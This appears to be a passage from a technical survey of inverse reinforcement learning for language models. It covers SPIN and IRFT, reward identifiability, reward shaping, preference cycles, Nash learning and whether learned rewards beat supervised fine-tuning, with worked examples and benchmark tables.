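The moving reference stops the oscillation described above, because a reward that compares the expert with the current policy gives the right correction for the current policy, though not for a fixed one. The table shows the policy's probabilities for A, B and C under exact updates in the three-response example.

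| Round | Fixed reference, β = 1 | Fixed reference, β = 0.5 | Moving reference, β = 1 | Moving reference, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 78%, 20%, 2% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 47%, 33%, 19% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2%, 10%, 88% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 54%, 32%, 14% |
| 3 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 98%, 2%, 0% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 57%, 31%, 12% |

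With a fixed reference and $\beta=0.5$, the second round produces a policy that mostly gives the expert's least favourite response. With a moving reference, exact updates approach the expert if $\beta$ is above 0.5, but they also overshoot at lower values.

Real training stops well short of exact solutions, so the table doesn't predict what will happen to a language model. In the tutorial's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, two rounds of the alternating IRL algorithm raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation with a maximum of 10, from 5.37 to 6.33 and then 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 in the first round but fell to 3.29 in the second. Chen and colleagues had reported steady improvement over successive rounds, and an overall rise from 5.94 to 6.78, so SPIN's stability seems to depend on training details.

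Li and colleagues derive a method close to SPIN by writing the IRL gradient in terms of the policy. The gradient becomes the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over demonstrations minus the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)$ over the model's own responses. The second average is always zero for responses freshly sampled from the current model, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. The contrast, which Li and colleagues find remarkable, therefore reduces to the SFT gradient. The first step of each SPIN round also points, on average, in the same direction as an SFT step on the same data.

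The methods differ from SFT only when the samples come from an older version of the policy or when the loss isn't linear. Both are true of SPIN after its first step, and of IRFT, the algorithm that Li and colleagues run. They present SPIN as a special case of IRFT. That is exactly right for the first round, but in later rounds the IRFT loss, as they write it, keeps the original reference while SPIN replaces it.

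### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

The same choice model can describe both kinds of human feedback, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible responses and a comparison is a choice between two. If a person who can give any response gives A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model predicts that, when choosing between only A and B, they pick A with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.3)=67\%$. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of 0.693.

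Li and colleagues use this connection in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly*, the method whose levels separate when it uses comparisons alone. Its full upper level adds the two log-likelihoods:

$$\max_\phi\;w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y|x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Any positive weight $w$ couples the two levels, because the first term depends on the optimal policy. The gradient is the sum of the IRL gradient and the ordinary reward-model gradient, so computing it doesn't require a Hessian either.

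The two terms put the reward on the same scale only if $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the demonstrations imply a gap of 0.069 between A and B, and the second term would predict that annotators prefer A only 52% of the time. Dividing the reward gap by $\beta$ in the second term would remove the mismatch. Li and colleagues include this division for ordinary reward modelling but leave it out of the combined objective. Even with the division, the model assumes that people are equally consistent when they write responses and when they judge them, which is a strong assumption if different people do the two jobs.

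### A reward from data alone

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, extend the two-level form from expert behaviour to any dataset of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. Developers usually fit generative models to such data by maximum likelihood. Benechehab and colleagues want to train them by reinforcement learning instead, partly because recent studies suggest that it makes a model forget less of what it already knew. They therefore need a reward, and they choose it by maximum likelihood:

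$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\theta^*(r)}(y|x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(r)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(\hat y,y)\big]+\lambda H\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The reward $r(\hat y,y)$ compares the model's output $\hat y$ with the recorded output $y$, so it can't score an answer to a question whose correct answer is unknown. This makes it more like a training loss than like the reward models in RLHF.

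They solve the problem exactly when the data and the model are both Gaussian and the reward is a negative squared distance. In one dimension, let the data have variance $s^2$ around their mean and let the reward be $-u(\hat y-y)^2$. The lower level gives the model the right mean for any positive $u$ and a variance of $\lambda/(2u)$, because a larger $u$ penalises spread more. The upper level is optimal when this variance equals $s^2$, so the best value is $u=\lambda/(2s^2)$. The reward should therefore penalise errors less when the data are noisier. With $\lambda=1$, the best $u$ is 0.5 for data with a variance of 1 and 0.125 for data with a variance of 4. In several dimensions, the optimal reward weights the errors by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. If the model must have the same variance in every direction, many weightings are equally good.

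With the optimal reward, the lower level minimises the KL divergence of the model from the data, whereas maximum likelihood minimises the divergence of the data from the model. The lower level therefore penalises the model for producing outputs that are improbable under the data distribution. In the Gaussian example, both directions have the same solution because the model can represent the data distribution exactly.

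On synthetic data, training with the optimal reward matched maximum likelihood training on held-out likelihood, and the mean and variance converged faster. It could not have exceeded the best possible likelihood on the training data, because the upper level maximises that same likelihood over only those models that are optimal for some reward. Any advantage must therefore lie in how training proceeds or how the model behaves on new data. Outside the Gaussian case, Benechehab and colleagues return to implicit differentiation, which they use to classify tabular data and to learn environment models for reinforcement learning. They cannot use the shortcut in the IRL gradient there, because a neural network's best response to an arbitrary reward has no simple formula.

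## What comparisons and demonstrations reveal about the reward

Training one reward on demonstrations and comparisons makes sense only if both are evidence about the same thing. Zeng and colleagues argue in their 2026 tutorial that they are, and conclude that RLHF's reward fitting is a special case of IRL because the same choice model covers both. The mathematics is right under three conditions, but real language models don't meet all of them.

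### RLHF as a special case of IRL

In IRL, the expert gives each response with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the same person may now choose only between $y_w$ and $y_l$. If taking away the other options leaves the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged, the person picks $y_w$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_r^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_r^*(y_w|x)+\pi_r^*(y_l|x)}=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

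With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Economists call the assumption about the ratio *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It is doubtful for text because the same message can have many wordings. Suppose an expert thinks an apology and a refund offer are equally good answers to a complaint, and gives each half the time. The apology has two equally common wordings and the refund offer has one, so each apology wording appears 25% of the time and the refund offer 50%. With a uniform reference policy, IRL gives the refund offer a reward 0.693 higher than either apology wording. If the expert had to choose between the refund offer and one of the apology wordings, the formula predicts the refund offer 67% of the time, when the right answer is 50%.

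If a more realistic reference policy also gives the three responses 25%, 25% and 50%, IRL correctly assigns them equal rewards, but the formula still predicts 67% because its second term now favours the refund offer. Ordinary reward-model training omits that term and gets 50%. For long responses, the term would be far too large. If each extra token halves a response's reference probability, a response that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less probable, and at equal rewards the formula predicts that people choose the shorter one 99.9% of the time. Omitting the term is better for RLHF, but it means that RLHF's reward fitting isn't exactly the special case that the derivation describes.

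The condition on $\beta$ is mostly a matter of units. The tutorial's last step omits it without comment, and Kusaka and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in their IRL problem because the reward's scale can absorb it. This is harmless when the reward is learned from one kind of data, but not when it is learned from two.

### Judging and producing

Other researchers distinguish the two methods. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses "reward learning" as the general term, with IRL for demonstrations and RLHF for comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) model how an expert plans for demonstrations, and how a labeller makes mistakes when ranking finished behaviour for comparisons.

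The distinction is justified because a labeller judges responses, while an expert has to produce them. Someone who can recognise an elegant proof may only be able to write a clumsy one. If IRL treats that person's proofs as free choices among all possible proofs, it will infer a reward that favours clumsiness. Comparisons avoid this mistake but allow others, such as missing an error in a proof that looks elegant.

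The amount of data matters too. Suppose an expert would write one bad response once in a million attempts and a worse one once in a billion. At $\beta=1$ and with a uniform reference policy, the reward gap is $\log 1000\approx6.9$, but no realistic set of demonstrations contains either response. A labeller who sees the two side by side can immediately tell which is worse. So the special case gives a principled way to combine the two likelihood functions, but it doesn't make comparisons and demonstrations interchangeable.

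### What comparisons and demonstrations leave open

A reward is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it uniquely. Neither comparisons nor demonstrations make the reward identifiable, even in the simple case where a whole response counts as one action. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Demonstrations can't determine the reward either, because adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The constant multiplies every weight in the policy by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one response removes this ambiguity.

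Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that RLHF and DPO learn only the difference in reward between two responses, not the true reward of each. They propose a Bayesian method that models each response's reward directly, and report that it beats Bradley–Terry reward models. The method may well generalise better, but demonstrations, like comparisons, do not determine the additive constant in the reward, so any absolute level it assigns must come from its prior assumptions about rewards.

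The missing constant doesn't change a policy trained on the reward, but it affects other uses. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first response is better, so a developer who discards every response scoring below 3 may lose good answers to some prompts and keep bad answers to others. The comparisons must also connect all the responses to a prompt. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, each pair has its own unknown constant. Raising the rewards of C and D by 3 would then fit the data equally well but change the policy a great deal.

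When a task can vary in length, comparisons between segments of equal length may not determine the optimal policy. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect these comparisons, but it can change a robot's behaviour. In a maze, a robot that loses 1 per step will hurry to the exit, while one that gains 1 per step will stay inside. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such rewards can have different optimal policies although they predict identical preferences. The same would happen with a reward for each token, where the constant would make the model's responses longer or shorter.

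### The scale of the reward

Demonstrations determine only the reward divided by $\beta$, but the usual model of comparisons does not include $\beta$. Training on both kinds of data, which the tutorial calls AIHF, therefore puts them on different scales unless $\beta=1$.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, the expert gives A twice as often as B, annotators prefer A two times out of three, and $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the reward that best fits the demonstrations, the comparisons, or both, with equal weight on the two log-likelihoods when both are used.

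| Data | Reward gap | Predicted annotator preference for A | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.069 | 52% | 67% |
| Comparisons only | 0.693 | 67% | 99.9% |
| Both | 0.076 | 52% | 68% |
| Both, with the gap in comparisons divided by β | 0.069 | 67% | 67% |

The expert and the annotators agree completely in this example, but the usual joint objective treats them as if they disagreed. The demonstrations dominate the result almost entirely, because a small change in the gap affects the policy's log-odds ten times as much as it affects the predicted preference.

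### Why inconsistent people reveal more

Perfectly consistent answers contain less information about the reward than inconsistent ones. If people always prefer A to B and B to C, the rewards could be 2, 1 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. The difference matters when a policy must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble's average reward is 1 in the first case, the same as B's, but 5 in the second.

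With Bradley–Terry noise, how often people choose the better of two options reveals the difference in reward between them. People choose the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 99.99% of the time when it is 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. The same is true of demonstrations, since an expert who always gives the best response shows which response is best but not by how much.

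Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 99% of the time. If their errors follow the logistic model, the reward gap between C and D is 4.6 times the gap between A and B. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is 3.8 times as large. And if all ten annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is infinite under both models. Comparisons therefore reveal the ranking of responses much more reliably than the sizes of the gaps between them.

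### Potential-based shaping

When a task takes several steps, one can move reward between steps without changing the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the transformation

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the *potential* $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs:

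$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the task, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the optimal policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make the learned policy suboptimal, except multiplying it by a positive number. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. With a potential, the robot would lose the bonus on each backward step.

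For a language model, shaping changes which tokens get credit. With no discounting, adding 5 to the reward for a token and subtracting 5 from the reward for whatever token comes next changes neither the optimal policy nor the comparisons of whole responses. Cai and colleagues want to learn rewards for these intermediate steps, which may help training. But demonstrations and whole-response comparisons can't show which tokens earned a response its reward.

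Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom remains when the expert's policy is optimal with an entropy bonus. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

The policy itself gives no information about $v$. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the action probabilities give only 300 independent numbers because they sum to one in every state. That leaves 100 free values, one per state. If a whole response is one action, the prompts are the only states where the policy chooses an action, and the free values are the constants $c(x)$.

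Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do, depending on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing complete trajectories leaves some reward shaping undetected. Noisy comparisons between fragments of every length would determine the reward of every possible step, but annotators would also have to compare a single step with nothing at all, and few could say whether half a sentence is better than no text.

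### Using a learned reward in a new setting

A reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough for imitation in the same environment, but it may not be enough in a different one. To explain why, Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. Predicting the new behaviour requires knowing what people want.

Suppose a courier can take a ferry, worth 2.5, or a bridge. The bridge is clear half the time, which is worth 4, and jammed otherwise, which is worth 0. Its average is 2, so the ferry is better. A learned reward that gives 0 for a clear bridge and 4 for a jam has the same average and predicts the same choice. If roadworks end and the bridge is clear 90% of the time, its true average rises to 3.6 and the courier should switch, but a policy trained on the learned reward would stay on the ferry because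 the learned average falls to 0.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure has no limit when the learned reward can depend on the next state. Demonstrations from one environment then put essentially no constraint on an action's average reward wherever the new environment behaves differently. In this example, directly comparing a clear crossing with a jam would rule out the false reward. Making the reward depend only on states and actions would avoid this ambiguity, but shaping could still cause errors like those that Kusaka and colleagues corrected by observing a follower under varied conditions.

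Their correction builds on another result from Cao and colleagues, who showed that two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes just two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant. For example, a student chooses between a course and a job, and the course leads to a single payoff one step later. The log-odds of choosing the course are the difference in immediate enjoyment plus $\gamma$ times the payoff. If a student with $\gamma=0.9$ takes the course 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2.0. This student might enjoy the course and expect little from it, or dislike it and expect a lot. A second student with the same tastes but $\gamma=0.5$ takes it 77% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.2. Solving the two equations gives a payoff of 2 and a difference in enjoyment of 0.2.

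*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the same idea. In practice, the two settings must be far apart. If the second student's discount factor were 0.89, an error of just 0.01 in the measured log-odds would shift the estimated payoff by 1.

This approach is mostly unavailable for text, because appending a token has the same effect in every setting. The equivalent problem for language models is separating an expert's preferences from their habits. Suppose an expert gives three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, IRL infers that the first response is the best. If the reference policy has the same frequencies as the expert, IRL infers that all three are equally good. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but the two rewards have different effects when used to train a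 new model with a uniform reference policy. The first produces the 60%, 30% and 10% frequencies again, while the second produces each response 33% of the time. A developer who wants to reuse a reward on another model therefore needs reason to think the original reference policy captured the expert's habits.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls the set of rewards that fit the data the *feasible set* and proposes a robust approach to this ambiguity. That seems wiser than treating one reward in the set as the true one, especially when those rewards lead to different policies.

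### When several policies are optimal

Even a fully known reward may not determine behaviour, because several policies can be optimal for it. A bilevel problem therefore also needs a rule for choosing among them. Zeng and colleagues choose the optimal policy with the highest entropy in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm*, but other rules can give the designer very different results.

Suppose the designer wants response A, and responses A and A′ share the highest reward. The reference policy gives A 30% of the time and A′ 10%. The designer's objective is measured as the probability of A, so its value depends on the rule for breaking ties.

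| Rule for choosing among optimal policies | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Optimistic: best for the designer | 100% |
| Pessimistic: worst for the designer | 0% |
| Highest entropy, the choice of Zeng and colleagues | 50% |
| Limit of a KL penalty as β shrinks to zero | 75% |

The last row follows from the closed-form policy, which multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor and so keeps their ratio at three to one. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore determine which of two equally rewarded responses is more likely, however small the penalty becomes.

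A designer who can adjust every reward separately can break the tie by giving A a tiny bonus. Ties matter more when the reward model can't distinguish A from A′, or when the designer is trying to infer someone else's reward and has no right to add a bonus.

### Preferences that form a cycle

In the cases so far, too many rewards fit the data, but when people disagree there may be none that fits, and collecting more data won't help. In the earlier example of three people, two thirds prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, so their pooled preferences form a cycle that no reward can fit.

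The fitted reward then depends on which pairs people compared. If the dataset contains only comparisons of response 1 with response 2 and of response 2 with response 3, the reward model ranks response 1 first and predicts that 80% of people prefer it to response 3, when only 33% do. If the dataset contains only comparisons of 2 with 3 and of 3 with 1, the model ranks response 2 first.

In on-policy training, the policy influences which pairs people see, so the reward may keep changing even though the annotators' opinions stay the same. A policy that favours response 1 produces many pairs containing it. Response 3 tends to beat response 1, so refitting raises the reward of response 3, and then that of response 2. With a uniform reference policy and complete refitting each round, small departures from equal probabilities die out at $\beta=1$ but grow if $\beta$ is below about 0.38.

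Zeng and colleagues' tutorial describes two ways to address this problem. A developer can fit the reward to a single person's preferences, which leaves everyone else's data unused, or do without a reward and learn the probability that people prefer one response to another. The second option, *Nash learning from human feedback*, aims for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither of two competing policies could gain by changing.

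For the original three people, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, as does a policy trained on the best-fitting reward with a uniform reference policy. The methods differ when the majorities in the cycle are unequal. Suppose two more people join, one who ranks the responses 3, 1, 2 and one who ranks them 1, 2, 3. Now 80% prefer 1 to 2, 60% prefer 2 to 3, and 60% prefer 3 to 1. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks response 1 highest, so without a KL penalty the policy would always give response 1, although three of the five people prefer response 3 to it. The Nash policy gives response 3 60% of the time and the other two 20% each.

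In a summarisation experiment cited in the tutorial, a version of Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that preference cycles were the reason it won. Nash learning also has to solve a game between two policies, which is harder than maximising a fixed reward.

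## Does a reward learned from demonstrations beat plain imitation?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and supervised fine-tuning can use the same demonstrations, but IRL takes much more work because the developer also has to train a reward model, generate new responses and run reinforcement learning. Researchers report that this extra work produced better language models in several experiments. This is puzzling because a developer who could solve both problems exactly would get the same policy from each.

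### Why the exact solutions are the same

As in DPO, any policy $\pi$ that assigns nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives back $\pi$. Finding the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable is therefore the same as finding the policy that makes them most probable, which is what SFT does.

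This argument holds for any amount of data. Suppose an expert gives responses A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, but a small dataset contains eight As, two Bs and no C. SFT with no limits on the policy ends at 80%, 20% and 0%. IRL overfits just as much if the reward has no limits, because it approaches the same policy by making the reward of C lower and lower.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a version of this result for single tokens. They start from IQ-Learn, the method that represents the reward and the policy by one Q-function. A language model already computes a number for every possible next token, called a *logit*, and converts these numbers into probabilities. If the logits serve as Q-values, token $a$ has probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ in state $s$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the implied reward for a token is $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. IQ-Learn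 maximises the total reward of the demonstrations minus the value of their prompts. For a demonstration of $H$ tokens, this is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi_Q(a_t|s_t).$$

The first equality only regroups the values, since $V$ is zero at the end of the response. The last expression is the SFT objective. The proof holds only without discounting and without a penalty on the size of the reward.

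*Beyond Imitation* correctly concludes that SFT learns a reward for every token as well as a policy. But demonstrations don't determine how to divide a response's reward among its tokens, so the learned reward is only one of many token rewards that explain the same behaviour.

Any real advantage of IRL must come from something the exact argument leaves out. The reward model or the policy may be too limited to represent every function, training may stop early, or the developer may add information that the demonstrations don't contain.

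### A reward may be simpler than a policy

Solving a sudoku takes a search, but checking the solution takes only one pass over the grid. From a few solved puzzles, a learner might learn the rule that no row, column or box repeats a digit. Reinforcement learning could then search for grids that satisfy the rule, which takes computation but no more examples. SFT would have the much harder task of learning from the same few puzzles which digit to write next.

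In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for learning from comparisons, where reinforcement learning on a reward model often beats direct training on the same data, although the two are equivalent in theory. They argue that when judging is easier than writing, the data are enough to learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. When they tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the advantage of online training largely disappeared.

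The idea also applies to demonstrations, but the training signal is different. A comparison shows which of two responses a person prefers, while a reward model trained to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses can use any difference between them. The simplest difference may be punctuation habits or typical length, and training on that reward would copy these features without improving the content.

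The explanation also requires training to favour simple rewards. In the IRL experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the reward model and the policy start from the same 7-billion-parameter network, so the reward model's size does not make the reward simpler. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to a simple form. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The reward depends only on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant.

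The equivalence with SFT no longer holds when the reward class is this small. Two responses with the same eight feature values get the same reward, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps their relative frequency from the reference policy. IRL therefore changes only what the features describe. This helps if the features capture what makes the demonstrations good and the rest is noise, but hurts if they miss something important.

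### Learning from the model's own responses

Unlike SFT, IRL trains on responses that the policy generates. When the exact IRL gradient is written in terms of the policy, these responses contribute zero on average. But they can matter when the policy is too limited to copy the expert.

Suppose an expert writes half of their letters with a formal greeting and ending, and the other half with a casual greeting and ending. A very limited policy has to choose the greeting and the ending independently. SFT makes each one formal half the time, because any other choice would make some demonstrations less probable. Half of the policy's letters then mix the two styles. A policy that maximises a reward for consistent letters would write only one kind, for example formal letters. It covers less of what the expert does, but every letter it writes is one the expert might have written.

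SFT minimises the KL divergence of the expert from the policy. Minimising the divergence of the policy from the expert instead favours the consistent letters. Zeng and colleagues note that this can be preferable when a developer wants to imitate only some aspects of the demonstrations, but that it requires generating new responses.

Solving the two-level problem exactly with the same limited policy would again produce a mix of the styles, because the upper-level objective is still the likelihood of the demonstrations. Practical IRL algorithms can avoid this because they fit the reward in a separate network and then train the policy to maximise it. Any resulting improvement comes from departing from the maximum-likelihood objective.

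A learned reward also lets developers train on prompts that have no demonstrations. That could be a large practical benefit, but the main experiments in *Beyond Imitation* and with PARED use the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning, so this benefit can't explain their gains.

### Do errors compound in long responses?

The oldest argument for IRL concerns long tasks. SFT teaches a model to continue expert-written text, but in use the model continues its own text. An early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

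Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a policy makes its first mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, and every step from that mistake onwards is worthless. On average, it loses about 0.05 steps in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task. The loss is about 90 times as large when the task is ten times as long, which is close to quadratic growth. Zeng and colleagues use this result to argue that SFT generalises less well than IRL, which can pursue the expert's goal in unfamiliar situations.

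Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that long tasks don't have to cause this penalty when the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. The older calculation holds the error rate per step fixed, but longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If the same parameters control every step, 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps provide ten times as many examples as 1,000 demonstrations of 10 steps. If the error rate per step falls to 0.01% as a result, the 100-step policy loses only 0.5 steps.

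In the simplest case, the expert never varies its choice in a given state and is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. With $n$ demonstrations, the shortfall in expected total reward is then at most of the order

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the highest total reward for one task. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. If a whole response gets one score between 0 and 1, then $R=1$ whatever the length of the response, and length alone adds nothing to the bound. If rewards add up over the steps, $R$ grows with the length and so does the bound, but linearly, not quadratically.

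These guarantees assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that training finds the minimum of the loss, neither of which is certain for a neural network. Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how optimisation errors affect the result. Errors may therefore still compound in practice, but the length of a response alone is not enough reason to expect IRL to do better. A reward model can also be wrong about text unlike its training data, so training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to recover from a mistake.

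### The first experiments with language models

Researchers tested several forms of IRL on language models in 2024. Li and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, reported improvements over SFT in their single-round experiments. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the SFT loss that links the estimated values of successive tokens. One version of this method works on a fixed dataset. According to Zeng and colleagues, whose tutorial Wulfmeier co-wrote, this kind of IRL kept responses diverse while maximising task performance.

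In *Inverse-RLignment*, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar worried that a classifier comparing expert text with model text would learn to recognise who wrote the text instead of what made it good. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the method therefore compares the model's responses before and after SFT. They used the resulting reward to pick the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar did not alternate between updating the classifier and training the policy, so their results concern the quality of a fixed reward.

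### Two rounds of IRL on a 7-billion-parameter model

In the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the comparison of alternating IRL with SPIN started from a Mistral 7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of AI-generated dialogues. The reward model started from the same checkpoint. The IRL rounds reused UltraChat, so they added no new expert data. Each model was then tested on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 two-turn conversations.

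| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

The total gain of 1.23 points is large for a ten-point scale. The evidence that an explicit reward helps is weaker. After one round, IRL is only 0.17 points ahead of SPIN, which has no separate reward model, and SPIN is slightly ahead on the first turn. If scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 between conversations, an average over 80 conversations would have a standard error of 0.28, so a difference of 0.17 could easily be chance.

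SPIN's collapse in the second round makes IRL look much better, but SPIN improved on SFT for all four models tested in *Beyond Imitation*. The table also lacks a control that used a similar amount of computation for more SFT or for reinforcement learning on another reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward that IRL inferred.

Zeng and colleagues also tested their reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Their model did better than the implicit rewards of the SFT and SPIN models. However, the SFT model's implicit reward was the log-probability of a response, which falls with every additional token, so it is a weak baseline for comparing responses of different lengths.

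### Rewards extracted from a fine-tuned model

Since the SFT model already contains a token reward, *Beyond Imitation* tries to train the model further on that reward. Using $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reward doesn't obviously improve the policy. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the SFT model is already optimal. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the most probable response, which tends to be short.

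The proposed method, *Dense-Path REINFORCE* (DPR), subtracts the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a|s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a|s).$$

Tokens that became more probable in the second half of fine-tuning get a positive reward. In one example, an answer multiplied overtime pay by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the first digit of the wrong number received a low reward. This one example suggests that the method could show where an answer goes wrong, which a single score for the whole answer does not.

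The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why this might work. For whole responses, and with a KL penalty measured from the SFT model, the best policy for this reward is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the checkpoint gives three responses with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and SFT ends at the expert's 60%, 30% and 10%. At $\beta=1$, the new optimum is 67%, 28% and 5%. The method keeps moving in the same direction as fine-tuning, past the expert. The result is a worse imitation, but it may be a better policy if the second half of SFT mostly improved the responses.

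The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset with many responses written by language models. GPT-4o compared each trained model with the SFT model on three sets of prompts. The table shows the results for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and the MT-Bench scores. A tie counts as half a win.

| Base model | Arena-Hard: SPIN | Arena-Hard: DPR | Arena-Hard: DPR without subtracting the checkpoint | MT-Bench: SFT | MT-Bench: SPIN | MT-Bench: DPR |
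|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 62.5% | 46.4% | 5.74 | 5.81 | 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4% | 55.2% | 44.9% | 6.83 | 6.98 | 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0% | 60.7% | 40.3% | 5.23 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
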